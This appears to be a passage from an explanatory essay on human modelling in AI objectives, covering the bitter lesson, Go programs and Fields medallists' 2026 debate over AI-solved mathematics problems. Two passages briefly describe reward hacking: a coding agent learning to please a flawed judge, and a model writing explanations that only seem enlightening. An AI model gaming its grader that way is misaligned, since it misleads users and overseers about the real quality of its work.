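They conclude that developers should decide early, because human modelling should be done very well if it is a good idea and avoided entirely if it is not. Developers of general-purpose language models have in effect chosen to model people, since they train on human writing, which is full of information about people. Developers can still leave people out of a Go program or a theorem prover that learns from scratch. For other systems, safety depends more on whether the reward favours the person and whether reviewers can check the results in a way the system has not learned to influence.

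### Disagreements about method and purpose

Sutton and Brynjolfsson can both be right, because Sutton is concerned with which method produces the most capable system, and Brynjolfsson with what people should want the system to do. Developers can settle a dispute about method by experiment, for example by training one Go program with human games and another without, then having them play each other. The results would not settle whether a Go program should win, teach or entertain.

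A developer can accept the bitter lesson and still include people in the reward. AssistanceZero, which was adapted from AlphaZero, is one example, and KataGo's bonus for points is a smaller one.

Whether to use human data also depends on what researchers want to find out. Physics World reports a talk in which David Silver said that giving a system the knowledge people already have does not answer AI's "deepest question", how it can learn for itself. For a researcher studying that question, leaving out human data is part of the experiment, even where including it would give better results.

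The two kinds of dispute overlap when a purpose is hard to measure. Most people would agree that a coding agent should help its user. But if the only available reward is a flawed judge's score, adding it to the objective could teach the agent to please the judge instead. Someone who shares the purpose may therefore reasonably object to making it a training objective.

### Mathematics in 2026

These arguments had a public test in mathematics in September 2026, when AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a $1 million prize. About a week later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal responded with a joint declaration (Howlett, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*, 2026). Terence Tao, one of the 25, published it on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026).

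The medallists accept that language models can solve major problems in many fields of mathematics. They object to AI companies using such problems as a benchmark, because solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a reliable sign that someone had found a new idea. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the idea over many years, until students could learn it from a textbook. The medallists fear that solutions will now arrive faster than people can absorb them, and that students will lose problems they could have used to develop their skills.

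Others had already raised similar concerns. Harris's *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (2026), which introduced an earlier declaration in June, described expanding human understanding as the primary goal of mathematics. More than 7,200 people had signed the medallists' declaration by 16 September, according to *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026).

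Gowers, who also has a Fields Medal, did not sign. He agrees that people learn from working on problems, but denies that all mathematicians have the same purpose. Some solve problems to understand, while others seek understanding to solve problems. Jacob Tsimerman, who won the medal in 2026 and did not sign either, belongs to the second group. Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026) reports that he most loves solving hard problems and being the first to do so. An objective that rewarded only understanding would leave out part of what such mathematicians value.

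Proofs and Prompts published two replies. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that standards of understanding have always changed. Mathematicians already rely on theorems they don't fully understand, so they can build on machine proofs too. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher at LMU Munich, agrees that understanding matters but finds it naive to expect companies to share mathematicians' goals. Universities and journals rewarded producing papers long before AI became good at it. Doğan also asks why anyone should assume that AI will learn to prove theorems but not to explain them.

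### How far the comparison with games holds

A proof checker such as Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it, so it can supply the same kind of reward as the rules of Go. In both fields, a system can earn that reward without anyone understanding how. But professional Go players' moves improved after strong programs became available, particularly once players could use the programs to analyse their own positions. Mathematicians might likewise learn more from questioning a model about their own attempts than from reading its finished proofs.

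But a program's victory at Go doesn't settle the next game, and people still hold tournaments against each other, whereas a theorem can be proved for the first time only once. If AI proves it first, that problem no longer offers Tsimerman's favourite part of mathematics. A proof is also useful in ways that a won game isn't, because other mathematicians and scientists can rely on the theorem even if they don't understand the proof. This makes a reward for correct results more defensible in mathematics than the medallists' declaration suggests.

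The loss to students may be less severe. Gowers recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11, starting with the case of cubes. He wrote down the cubes (1, 8, 27, 64, 125), then the differences between neighbours (7, 19, 37, 61), then the differences between those (12, 18, 24), which go up by 6 each time. He found a similar pattern for other powers, which later helped him understand the topic much better at school. Euler had proved the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier, so a problem doesn't have to be unsolved to teach someone. But Gowers didn't know about Euler's proof, and he dreamed of solving the whole problem. Students who know that a machine can answer any question they choose may not try as hard.

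Developers who wanted to reward understanding would first have to measure it. Grant Sanderson, who makes educational videos about mathematics, proposes in *If math is more than proof* (2026) that universities give credit for *motivated explanations*, which show how someone could have thought of an idea. While a proof can begin with a definition that seems to come from nowhere, a motivated explanation first presents the problem the definition solves, and may start with a wrong idea that it then corrects. Readers can judge such an explanation by asking whether it is clear where each new idea came from. Sanderson admits that the answer is partly subjective and that no program will ever check these explanations the way Lean checks proofs.

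A model trained on readers' approval could learn to write explanations that feel enlightening but teach little, like the transport designs that only look good. A stricter test would check whether readers could then solve new problems unaided, as Kulveit and colleagues propose for software and as Schut and colleagues did with four grandmasters. Mathematics has an advantage over most other fields because a proof checker can confirm that a theorem is true, however persuasive the explanation is, while people judge how well the explanation helped them understand it.
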